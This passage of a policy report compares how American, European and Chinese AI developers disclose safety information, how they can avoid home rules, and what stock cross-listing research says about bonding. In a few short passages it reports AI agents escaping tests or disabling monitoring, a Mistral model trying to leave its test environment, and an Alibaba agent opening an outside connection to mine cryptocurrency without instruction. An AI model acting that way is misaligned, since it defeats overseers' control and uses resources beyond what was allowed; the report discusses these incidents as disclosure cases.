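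The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause development if a model became too dangerous. Competition is a better explanation for this than SB 53. Several of the revised promises depend on what rivals do, and OpenAI added a clause of that kind in April 2025, months before California passed the law. SB 53 might also have encouraged the changes, because California can't punish a company for breaking a promise it has withdrawn.

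SB 53 doesn't seem to have prompted foreign developers to publish frameworks either. By 3 June, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral still had none. This is weak evidence about whether the law can influence foreign companies, since it may not require any of these four to have a framework. Alibaba easily passes the $500 million revenue threshold, but the requirement also depends on how much computing power a company has used in training, which outsiders can only estimate.

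### OpenAI, Mistral and Alibaba on five items

A system card normally covers most of the items in the next table. The evidence on OpenAI and Alibaba comes mainly from the summer edition of the AI Safety Index, although OpenAI's incidents are more recent. The evidence on Mistral dates from October 2026, when the company released Mistral Large 4.

| | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
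| Dangerous-capability tests | Among the widest coverage of risks | Hacking scores, presented as strengths | Little for reviewers to assess |
| Outside testing | Several testers, some of them paid | Security firms, partners and state authorities | Little for reviewers to assess |
| Known failures | Reports on agents that escaped tests or disabled monitoring | A remark to Reuters about attempts to leave the test environment | More open than its Chinese peers about misaligned behaviour |
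| Safeguards | Required by its framework at set danger levels | Refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests in its own tests | Safety work by both the model team and a company security team |
| Incidents | Published, some after outsiders found them | None known to have caused harm | An agent acted without permission |

Mistral and OpenAI treat similar test results very differently. Mistral announced that its model had solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and that it could reproduce and patch real security flaws better than any other model. It noted that several American models score near zero on reproducing and patching flaws because they refuse to do it. An American system card would typically treat such results as a reason for stronger safeguards, but Mistral treats them mainly as a selling point, since defenders also need to reproduce a flaw before they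 can fix it.

Between the preview on 6 October and the release of the weights on 29 October, Mistral gave security experts, selected partners and state authorities a less restricted version to test. But it described the early testers only as governments and enterprises (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), so outsiders can't judge how independent they were. Mistral also kept training the model during those weeks. Its score on a test of coding in a terminal rose from 28% to 41%, so the testers probably spent at least part of that time on a weaker model than the public received.

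The safeguard figure has a similar weakness. Mistral measured the 96.6% refusal rate on three public sets of harmful requests and reported that it was the highest of the open models it compared. But anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. OpenAI can update the safeguards on its own servers and close the accounts of people who misuse its models, but Mistral can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

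Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters that the company's new model had tried to go beyond its test environment and that software had contained the attempts, according to CNA's *France's Mistral announces new AI model*. Nobody was harmed, so neither the EU's definition of a serious incident nor California's would clearly cover this. Mistral therefore disclosed something its home law probably didn't require, but Reuters reported it in a single sentence. OpenAI published much more about its own models' escapes, but those had caused damage.

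Alibaba's record on disclosing failures is better than its grades suggest. Researchers working with the company reported in a technical paper that during training, an AI agent called ROME opened a connection to an outside server and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency, without being told to do either. The index's reviewers were probably referring to this episode when they described "agentic behaviors without permission", which they thought Alibaba had handled properly. No Chinese rule clearly required the company to publish it.

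OpenAI's fuller disclosure also exposes it to more criticism. It was the only company to explain how its outside testing related to its internal use of models, and it admitted that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The reviewers considered this a serious gap. Companies that disclosed nothing on the subject may have the same gap or a worse one.

In these three cases, the American developer published the most about extreme risks, but all three developers disclosed at least one failure that the law may not have required them to publish. One company can't represent every developer in its jurisdiction. If the comparison had used xAI instead of OpenAI, American disclosure would look much weaker.

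### Other explanations for the differences

Company size explains little of the difference in how much developers publish. Alibaba has far more employees than Anthropic but publishes much less about safety. Writer, a startup, scored about twice as high as OpenAI on the Transparency Index.

Companies whose scored models had open weights averaged 50 on the Transparency Index, against 35 for the others, although IBM accounts for much of that lead. In the AI Safety Index the pattern reverses, because Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all release open weights and none has a framework. This may be because releasing weights reveals a lot about the model itself, while a framework largely describes safeguards that the developer stops controlling once people download the model. Every foreign company in the AI Safety Index releases open weights and the American ones mostly keep their best models closed,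 so the nine scores can't separate the effect of openness from that of home jurisdiction.

Stanford CRFM reports that four companies that sell only to other businesses received about five times as many points as the rest on the Transparency Index's questions about data and computing. Business customers can ask for documents before they sign a contract, and a company that has prepared them for one customer can publish them with little extra work. Mistral also sells to businesses and governments but scored 18, perhaps because its customers care more about running the model themselves and depending less on American suppliers.

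Companies with publicly traded shares did not consistently score higher on safety. Among the Chinese and European companies, Z.ai and Alibaba, which are publicly traded, scored higher than DeepSeek and Mistral, which are not. But Anthropic and OpenAI, while still private, scored higher than Google DeepMind and Meta.

Anthropic has built much of its reputation on safety. According to CNA, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called American executives' warnings of an existential threat self-serving. A long document on catastrophic risk would therefore fit badly with what he tells customers. A company's reputation and strategy can also change while its home jurisdiction stays the same. Of the six companies in all three editions of the Transparency Index, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 and were the bottom two in 2025.

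For China, the most important explanation is that developers report to the state, so public documents may show only a small part of what they disclose. Chinese companies must register certain algorithms with the government and pass security assessments before they offer some services, according to the Future of Life Institute. The national standard for these assessments is formally voluntary, but companies follow it because officials use it to judge compliance. Penalties under the various laws can reach 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of turnover, and officials can have an app removed from stores.

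The Institute gave its reviewers a summary of these rules so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies purely by American habits. The rules probably explain much of the difference in publishing, but they explain silence about extreme risks less well, because no binding national rule in China explicitly covered those risks when the reviewers graded the companies. A developer that reports nothing publicly about biological weapons may therefore have reported little about them to the state either.

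Mistral has signed the EU's Code, so the AI Office may have received documents from it that the public hasn't seen. Most other countries have little confidential reporting to make up for what developers don't publish. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

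The data support a link between being American and publishing a safety framework, but they don't show that liability at home causes it. There are only nine companies, and the five American ones are all run from one state, so a single company's decision can change the averages noticeably. A better test would follow a developer as it grows past SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold for frameworks. Its home jurisdiction, customers and reputation would change little that year, so a sudden improvement in what it published would be fairly good evidence that the law caused it.

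## Checking whether a developer can avoid its home rules

A developer can sometimes change its home jurisdiction or the law there, though comparing American, European and Chinese developers treats both as fixed. The table is a checklist of ways to change either, along with two that mainly help a developer avoid host jurisdictions' rules.

| Way out | What it costs | How an outsider would notice | AI case |
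| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move the headquarters or registration | Legal fees for the registration; staff and goodwill for the headquarters | Company registers, and where the executives work | Manus moved from China to Singapore |
| Withhold or delay a model in one region | Sales there | Licence terms and lists of supported countries | Meta's Llama models that handle images |
| Use a model only inside the company | Sales of that model | Rarely, unless staff speak up or something goes wrong | OpenAI's unreleased prototype |
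| Stay under a legal threshold | A weaker model or a smaller business | Revenue from accounts; computing power only by estimate | DeepSeek-V3, though probably not on purpose |
| Sign part of a voluntary code, or none of it | More questions from the regulator | The published list of signatories | xAI signed one chapter, Meta none |
| Get the home rule overridden | Lobbying and lawsuits, which rivals can share | Bills, court filings and lobbying records | The campaign against US state AI laws |

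### Leaving California

In 2025 OpenAI's leaders discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the company's restructuring, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder (*OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*). About $19 billion of investment depended on the restructuring. OpenAI said it had no concrete plans to move, and the Journal called leaving a "last-ditch" possibility, according to Bisnow. OpenAI stayed, and the deal that followed included its conditional promise to remain in the state.

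Under the *Hertz* test, relocating the senior managers could be enough to move the headquarters. Tesla moved its headquarters to Texas in 2021 and then opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto, California, in 2023. If OpenAI did the same, California's courts would lose general jurisdiction over the company, but they could still hear claims about tests its engineers ran in San Francisco or about harm to Californians. SB 53 also has no clause limiting it to companies based in the state.

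To get further from California's rules, OpenAI would also have to move its engineers. California refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so an engineer who didn't want to live in Texas could quickly leave for Anthropic. That is a serious risk for a company that depends on a few thousand researchers.

A developer may gain more from threatening to leave its home jurisdiction than from leaving. California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, which gives its politicians a reason to keep both companies happy. The attorney general still sued OpenAI in November.

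### Manus and China

Manus makes an AI agent that carries out computer tasks with little supervision. It began in the Chinese city of Wuhan and moved its registration to Singapore in 2025 to get around American limits on investment in Chinese AI, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*. The rule it wanted to avoid was therefore American and unrelated to safety. Manus also drastically cut its Chinese team and stopped serving users in China, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy the company for a reported $2 billion.

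In April 2026 China's economic planning agency prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to withdraw from it (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). Before the order, the Financial Times reported that China was preventing two of Manus's founders from leaving the country, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*. A lawyer quoted by Caixin Global (2026) thought that Manus's relocation and transfers of data abroad had helped trigger China's review. Meta and Manus separated, and by September Manus was operating independently again.

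China could undo the sale of a Singapore company to Meta, an American one, because the founders were within China's reach and Meta had business reasons not to defy it. This supports giving little weight to where a developer is registered when identifying its home jurisdiction.

China has since made leaving harder. New rules on investment abroad took effect on 1 July and affect companies that use Singapore as a gateway (Lim and Loo, 2026, *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion*). Top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek face travel restrictions, and some executives' spouses and children now need approval even for short trips (The Business Times, 2026, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*). Some companies have moved their holding companies from places like the Cayman Islands to the mainland.

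Founders still leave China, but more discreetly or earlier. The Hindustan Times article describes start-ups with founders of several nationalities, and people who arrive in Singapore with little more than an idea. Fortune (2026) also predicted that founders would set up abroad from the beginning. Leaving is easiest for a company that has not built anything yet and nearly impossible for an established one like Alibaba.

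China's controls protect technology and ownership, so a developer could be unable to leave China and still owe the public almost no safety information.

### Withholding a model from a region

In July 2024 Meta said it wouldn't release its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. That September, the Llama 3.2 licence withheld rights to the multimodal models from individuals living in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there, but still let Europeans use products that other companies had built on the models. Meta repeated the restriction for Llama 4 in April 2025. The dispute was mainly about using Europeans' personal data for training.

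The clause cost Meta little revenue because Meta gave the models away. The clause also had a legal advantage, which became clear in July 2025 when the European Commission published guidelines on general-purpose models. Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from a model's distribution, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there counts as the model's provider. That company then takes on the developer's duties, though it knows much less about how the model works.

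OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so staying out of the EU would mean giving up a market of about 450 million people. They are more likely to delay a release there. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in most EU countries in February 2025, less than three months after its American release. Delaying doesn't remove any duty, but it gives a developer time to prepare its documents.

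A developer cannot avoid SB 53 by withholding a model, because the law's definition of a frontier developer depends on training the model. By contrast, China's interim measures cover services offered to the mainland public, so a Chinese developer that serves only foreigners can avoid them without moving its engineers. Manus had already stopped serving China before the Meta deal, but China used its powers over investment to intervene.

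### Keeping a model inside the company

A developer that never releases a model also avoids part of its home law. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, so a model that only employees use needs no report. A large developer's framework and its confidential summaries to the state must still cover internal use. In the EU, most duties begin when a model is placed on the market, and the research exemption makes it even less certain which duties apply to an unreleased model.

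General law at home is harder to avoid. California's suit against OpenAI covers the test of its unreleased prototype. But the state learned of that test because the models attacked another company. If they had stayed inside OpenAI's network, perhaps nobody outside the company would have heard about the prototype.

A developer that keeps a model for internal use loses sales, but it can still use the model to write code, run experiments, or generate training data for a smaller model that it does sell. It therefore gives up less than a drug company would by keeping a new drug in the laboratory, and outsiders have few ways to notice the internal use.

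Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would narrow this gap. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

### Staying under a threshold

SB 53 applies above 10^26 training operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used training chip, manages roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a long run, so reaching the threshold takes

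10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

or about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour that is about $140 million, so the companies with the best models passed it some time ago.

A developer can still build a strong model below the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that DeepSeek-V3, which competed with leading American models when it came out in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. That is under a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about 3% of California's. DeepSeek's limited access to advanced chips explains this low figure better than a wish to avoid regulation. But Epoch AI also estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by about two thirds a year, so developers can build better models below a fixed threshold each year.

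Staying under California's $500 million revenue threshold costs more, because it means not growing. This is practical only for a company that investors will fund without sales. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 with no product. Outsiders don't know whether it has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and nothing suggests that it delayed sales because of a law.

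The FRONTIER Act would define a large developer as one with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion of spending would be large under this definition but not under SB 53. A laboratory with no revenue would not be large under either.

### Refusing a voluntary code

Meta declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Later that month xAI said it would sign the chapter on safety and security, but called other parts harmful to innovation. It did not sign the chapters on transparency and copyright.

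xAI's choice has a limited effect on safety disclosure because the chapter it signed contains the incident deadlines and the confidential model reports. Meta avoided both, including the five-day deadline for reporting a theft of model weights.

A company faces no immediate penalty for refusing to sign the Code, and the published list of signatories makes a refusal easy to see. The later consequences have grown since the AI Office's powers to fine took effect in August 2026. A company that hasn't signed has to show by other means that it complies with the Act, and the Commission has warned that it may send such companies more requests for information. By refusing to sign, Meta accepted closer scrutiny in return for the freedom to argue about what the Act requires.

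### Getting the home rule overridden

Federal law can override state law through preemption. American developers have more to gain from preemption than from moving, because they wouldn't have to relocate anyone.

The first major attempt to block state AI laws failed on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cutting off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author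 of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later. Federal pressure was more effective against weaker targets. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a state bill on frontier AI was "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee unanimously but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against it by xAI and the Justice Department. The privacy group EPIC, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), says the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. Illinois still passed its frontier law that summer.

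Congress returned to the subject in June with a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft also contained federal duties on transparency and incidents (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). More than 200 state lawmakers objected to the freeze. On 23 July, two of the same representatives followed with the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states, with no time limit, from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets, so the word "new" does not appear to spare existing laws.

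Developers wouldn't necessarily be better off under the FRONTIER Act. Its basic penalty is up to $1 million per violation per day, so a breach lasting 30 days could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The definition of an incident in the summary includes any theft of model weights and any loss of control, even if no one is injured. The July attack on Hugging Face would fit that definition much more easily than California's. The bill would also preserve generally applicable laws, so California could still have sued OpenAI over unfair competition and public nuisance.

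Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would survive. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and Democrats will have only about 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. A law that overrides SB 53 would have to pass a Democratic Congress, and one that protects it would need the support of Trump, who has spent a year attacking state AI laws. The most likely outcome for the next two years is probably that SB 53 stays as it is.

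The White House has meanwhile turned to voluntary promises. Leaders of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a one-page accord on internal evaluations, outside audits and reviews by their boards. Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Developers can cite the accord to argue that states needn't legislate, but it sets no penalty for breaking it.

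The industry argues against state laws on the grounds that complying with many of them is costly. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, warned that some services might withdraw from states where compliance becomes too hard. That is a fair worry for small firms, but it is less convincing for frontier developers because New York and Illinois copied much of SB 53.

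### Evidence from pollution, banking and privacy

Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) argues that differences between countries' AI rules let companies operate from permissive countries and reach strict markets through intermediaries, but it names no AI company that has done so. Studies of older industries have much more data.

*Exporting Pollution* (Ben-David, Jang and colleagues, 2021) compared where nearly 2,000 large listed companies based in 48 countries emitted carbon dioxide between 2008 and 2015 with how strict each country's environmental policies were. Companies from strict countries emitted less at home and more abroad, particularly in countries with weaker rules. This shift was stronger in heavily polluting industries and at poorly governed companies. But the companies' total emissions were lower, so strict home rules still had some benefit overall.

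Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, studied bank lending from 26 countries to 120 others between 1996 and 2007. Banks moved money towards countries with lighter regulation than their own, but not much unless the destination was also a developed country that protected property and creditors well.

Both studies compare countries that differ in many ways besides regulation, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The banking result still fits the AI cases. Manus chose Singapore, which has reliable courts and easy access to foreign capital. An AI developer looking for weaker safety law would probably also want those things, along with electricity, chips and engineers. Most places that offer all of these have some rules.

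Privacy law offers a closer parallel because it involves some of the same companies. Under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, the regulator in the country of a company's main European establishment leads cross-border cases against it. For Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok, that country is Ireland. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in 2021 that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. The Irish regulator also proposed lower penalties than other countries' regulators wanted. It suggested a fine of €30–50 million for WhatsApp in 2021, and the others made it raise this to €225 million. In 2023 it proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of data to the United States, and they made it impose one of €1.2 billion.

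Google and Facebook gained a slower regulator by being based in Ireland, but this was not necessarily deliberate arbitrage. They had opened their Irish offices years before the GDPR, largely for the country's low corporate tax. More recently, OpenAI established its European headquarters in Dublin while Italy's privacy regulator was investigating ChatGPT, and the Italian regulator then had to refer any continuing breaches to its Irish counterpart.

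The AI Act puts the Commission in charge of supervising general-purpose models, so a developer can't get lighter supervision by opening an office in a lenient member state.

### When large markets export their rules

The legal scholar Anu Bradford described the opposite force in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, both called *The Brussels Effect*. A strict rule in a large market can spread worldwide because companies apply it everywhere. Bradford argues that this happens when the market is too big to abandon, the regulator can enforce the rule, the rule is stricter than those elsewhere, the people it protects can't easily move away, and making separate versions of the product would cost too much.

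In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. The sites reduced their connections to outside technology companies, such as those that run advertising trackers, and so did sites that the law didn't bind. The technology companies may have changed their products for everybody, which would be the Brussels effect working through suppliers.

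A company can make two versions of a contract at almost no cost. In April 2018, just before the GDPR took effect, Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America had a contract with its American company instead of its Irish one. Facebook promised everyone similar privacy controls, but those users could no longer rely on EU law.

Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, argued in 2022 that the AI Act would have only a limited Brussels effect. Engler expected the effect to be strongest for AI built into products that companies already sell worldwide, and weaker for systems they adapt to local use. Developers can easily vary safety documents between jurisdictions, so these documents seem closer to Facebook's contracts than to the websites' trackers.

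California's large market also makes its law harder to avoid by moving. A developer that moved to Texas would still want customers in a state of 39 million people, and California's attorney general could sue over what the developer told them.

### Which ways out are cheap

A frontier developer is tied to its home more by its staff than by its computers. OpenAI's largest computing site is in Abilene, Texas, so it could leave California without leaving many chips behind. Leaving the United States would be far harder, because a developer would need power, buildings and, for many destinations, an American export licence for the chips, and would have to persuade thousands of people to emigrate. Changing only the place of registration costs little, but the staff stay where they are.

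Leaving the EU is expensive for a developer that sells access to its models, because it loses customers there, but not for one that gives its models away. A developer can easily refuse to sign a code, but the AI Act still applies. Seeking federal preemption of state laws costs each company little, since the industry shares the expense. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support AI-friendly candidates. That is a small sum compared with the value of a frontier developer, but after a year and a half of attempts at preemption, SB 53 is still in force.

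Of the easy ways for a developer to avoid its home rules, keeping a model inside the company should worry regulators most. The developer needs no permission and keeps much of the benefit, and outsiders see nothing unless the model does damage. A regulator or insurer can at least ask when employees began using a model and compare that date with the date of its system card. A gap of several months would mean that the company's most capable system had no public safety document during that time.

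## Judging whether a foreign stock listing binds a company

A company from a country with weak courts can choose stricter rules by listing its shares in New York, where it accepts duties to investors that it would not have at home. If those duties make companies more truthful, a regulator or insurer has some reason to trust an AI developer that lists there, even if its home liability rules are weak. Economists and lawyers have tested this idea on hundreds of companies from other industries, and they still disagree.

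### The bonding argument

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, and René Stulz, a finance professor at Ohio State, each made this argument in 1999. Where courts are weak, investors worry that a company's founders will hide bad news or take money out of the business, so they pay less for its shares. Even honest founders get the lower price, because dishonest ones would make the same promises.

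A New York listing exposes a company to legal penalties if it breaks those promises, which is called legal bonding. The company must register with the SEC and publish audited accounts and detailed annual reports. If it misleads investors, it faces fines, prosecution and class actions, which are lawsuits on behalf of many investors. Investors pay more for the shares because they know the company can be punished for lying.

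In an example with invented figures, the founders of a developer are selling shares that would be worth $1 billion if the company were always candid. Later they will be able to gain $100 million by hiding a problem. That would cost the new investors $200 million, because the problem gets worse while nobody deals with it. The chance of discovery is 20%, and the penalty at home is $10 million.

| | Listed at home only | Listed in New York, with $600 million in extra penalties |
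| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected penalty for hiding the problem | 20% of $10 million = $2 million | 20% of $610 million = $122 million |
| What the founders will do | Hide it | Disclose it |
| What investors pay | $800 million | $1 billion |
| What the founders end up with | $800 million + $100 million − $2 million = $898 million | $1 billion − $30 million in listing costs = $970 million |

The founders are better off accepting the threat of punishment if they can't escape it later. Licht's *Cross-Listing and Corporate Governance* explains the law professor Edward Rock's comparison of American securities regulation to a lobster trap, which is easy to enter and hard to leave. If the founders could end the listing just before the problem appeared, investors would go back to paying $800 million.

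The example also assumes that the founders pay the penalties themselves, but usually the company or its insurer pays. If the company paid the $600 million and the founders owned half the company, their expected loss would be only about $60 million, and they would again gain by hiding the problem.

### The cross-listing premium

If the argument is right, investors should value companies with a New York listing more highly than similar companies without one. Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2004), in *Why Are Foreign Firms Listed in the U.S. Worth More?*, tested this with Tobin's q, roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. At the end of 1997, foreign companies whose shares traded in the United States had ratios 16.5% higher than other companies from the same country, and those on a major exchange had ratios 37% higher. Investors also put a higher value on the listed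 companies' growth opportunities, especially if the companies came from countries with poor investor protection.

This doesn't prove that the listing caused the premium, since companies with good prospects may be more likely to list. A listing also brings benefits unrelated to law, such as more buyers for the shares and more attention from analysts. Licht (2003) thought that companies listed abroad mainly for cheaper finance and visibility, and tolerated the regulation to get them.

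Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2009) compared New York and London listings from 1990 to 2005. They found a premium for New York listings in every year, even after allowing for fixed differences between companies, and none for London's main market in any year. This fits legal bonding quite well, because a London listing added few disclosure duties and almost no threat of class actions. But Gozzi, Levine and Schmukler (2008) studied companies that raised money or listed abroad, and found that Tobin's q rose shortly before and during the move and fell sharply the year after. That fall is evidence against bonding, because a company that had bound itself should keep the gain.

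### Siegel's evidence from Mexico

A threat of punishment binds a company only if somebody carries it out. In *Can Foreign Firms Bond Themselves Effectively by Renting U.S. Securities Laws?* (2005), the economist Jordan Siegel examined how often the SEC and private investors had enforced the law against foreign companies listed in the United States, and concluded that neither had done so effectively.

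Siegel then studied Mexican companies. Some insiders took assets from their companies despite the American listing and went unpunished. Other companies listed in New York kept a clean record through an economic downturn and later had better long-term access to outside finance. Siegel calls this reputational bonding. The listing let analysts and lenders watch how these companies behaved when money was short, and the prospect of future finance gave insiders a reason to behave well.

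Even when the SEC did act, the legal penalty could be small. In 2005 it accused Ricardo Salinas Pliego, chairman of the Mexican broadcaster TV Azteca, of hiding a personal profit of $109 million on dealings in an affiliated company's debt. Salinas settled the next year for $7.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, and by then TV Azteca had left the New York Stock Exchange.

Licht had reached a harsher view than Siegel, arguing that the SEC deliberately gave foreign companies weaker rules on the matters that concern insiders and then seldom enforced the rules that remained. In his view, governance either deters companies from listing in strict markets or leads regulators to excuse them from the strictest rules. Whether the SEC stayed so lenient after the early 2000s is disputed.

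### What happened when *Morrison* reduced the threat of lawsuits

In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australians who had bought the bank's shares in Australia sued in the United States over alleged fraud at its Florida subsidiary. For forty years, American courts had accepted some such cases if enough of the misconduct or its effects took place in the United States. The Supreme Court ruled that the main ban on securities fraud covers only shares traded on an American exchange or bought in the United States. After the ruling, foreign companies with American listings faced smaller class actions, because people who had bought the same company's shares elsewhere could no longer join.

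In *What Makes the Bonding Stick*, Licht, Poliquin, Siegel and a fourth author (2017) used the ruling as a natural experiment, an outside event that changes one thing for some companies so that researchers can compare them with others. If the threat of class actions made foreign companies more trustworthy, their shares should have fallen when investors learned the threat was shrinking. The fall should have been largest for companies that traded mostly outside the United States and for those from countries with weak institutions.

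Investors learned during the oral argument on 29 March 2010 that justices from both wings of the Court disliked suits like this one. The researchers preferred that date to the day of the written decision in June because Congress was finishing the Dodd-Frank Act within 24 hours of the decision. They had usable American share prices for 575 foreign companies and home-market prices for 397. For each company they calculated an abnormal return, meaning how far its share price moved beyond what the wider market would predict.

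The shares rose by between 0.6% and 1.1% compared with those of similar companies that had no American listing. Other methods gave smaller gains or no significant change. Companies with more of their share trading outside the United States gained more, which is the opposite of the prediction. Some tests, but not all, also found larger gains for companies from countries with weaker institutions. Bond prices hardly moved, so shareholders didn't gain at the expense of lenders.

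The researchers also checked whether companies' disclosure got worse in the following months. The companies didn't manipulate their earnings more, and they didn't surprise analysts or change auditors more often. The chance of an investor class action fell by less than one percentage point, and the SEC's enforcement actions didn't change noticeably. The gap between buying and selling prices didn't widen, as it would have if traders feared that insiders were hiding more. Traders also didn't move their trading to New York, where they would have kept the right to sue.

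Licht and colleagues conclude that a listing's value did not come from class actions. They point out that the company or its insurer usually pays the settlement and the executives who lied rarely pay anything, so shareholders largely compensate each other while lawyers take a large share.

These findings have limits. A share price movement of half a percent over a day or so could have other causes, and 166 of the companies came from Canada, which already protects investors well. In a separate study, Naughton and others found that foreign companies volunteered less information after *Morrison*, a result that Licht and colleagues call puzzling. Licht and colleagues also say their own results are stronger evidence against legal bonding than for reputational bonding.

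### What happened when leaving became easier

Before 2007 a foreign company found it hard to leave the American reporting system. It could take its shares off the exchange, but it had to keep filing reports with the SEC unless fewer than 300 people in the United States held its shares. To establish that number, it had to count shareholders who held through banks and brokers around the world. Even if it fell below 300, its duties were only suspended, and they resumed if the number of American holders rose above the limit again.

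The SEC's Rule 12h-6, which took effect in June 2007, replaced this count with a test of trading volume. A foreign company can end its duties permanently if American trading makes up no more than 5% of its worldwide average over 12 months. A company with more American trading can delist and wait a year. Either way, the company must have filed reports and had its main listing abroad for at least a year, and must not have recently sold new shares to the American public.

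A 2011 conference paper, *Benefits of International Cross-Listing and Effectiveness of Bonding*, looked for changes after the rule. Its sample covers 13,108 companies between 1995 and 2009. Of them, 500 were listed on major American exchanges and 1,033 traded over the counter, outside the exchanges. The over-the-counter companies served as a comparison group because they usually had no SEC reporting duties that they could end.

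The premium for exchange-listed companies fell significantly after 2007, while the premium for over-the-counter companies stayed about the same. Exchange-listed companies had been raising unusually large amounts by selling new shares outside the United States, and that advantage mostly disappeared. In companies with two classes of shares, investors began to pay more for shares with extra votes, as they tend to do when control gives insiders more chance to enrich themselves. The premium and new share sales fell more for companies from countries with weak investor protection.

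The lobster-trap argument predicts all of this, but the financial crisis began in the same year. The comparison with over-the-counter companies helps, but exchange-listed companies differ from them in size and growth, and a crisis may reduce the value of fast-growing companies more. The data also end less than three years after the rule. The crisis doesn't affect studies of the days when the SEC announced the rule in the same way, and these studies found that shares of listed companies from weakly regulated countries fell.

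### Why the two results may differ

*Morrison* removed one group of claimants. A foreign company still had to file the same reports, the SEC could still punish it, and anyone who bought its shares in New York could still sue. Rule 12h-6, by contrast, let a company drop all its reporting duties. That weakens both legal and reputational bonding, because analysts and lenders have less to read once the reports stop. A smaller premium after 2007 is therefore evidence that the listing package as a whole was valuable, but it doesn't show that lawsuits were the valuable part.

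The two results are compatible if foreign buyers' lawsuits cost companies about as much as they were worth to investors, while regular reports and the difficulty of leaving were worth much more than they cost. This would also explain why investors didn't move their trading to New York to keep a right to sue.

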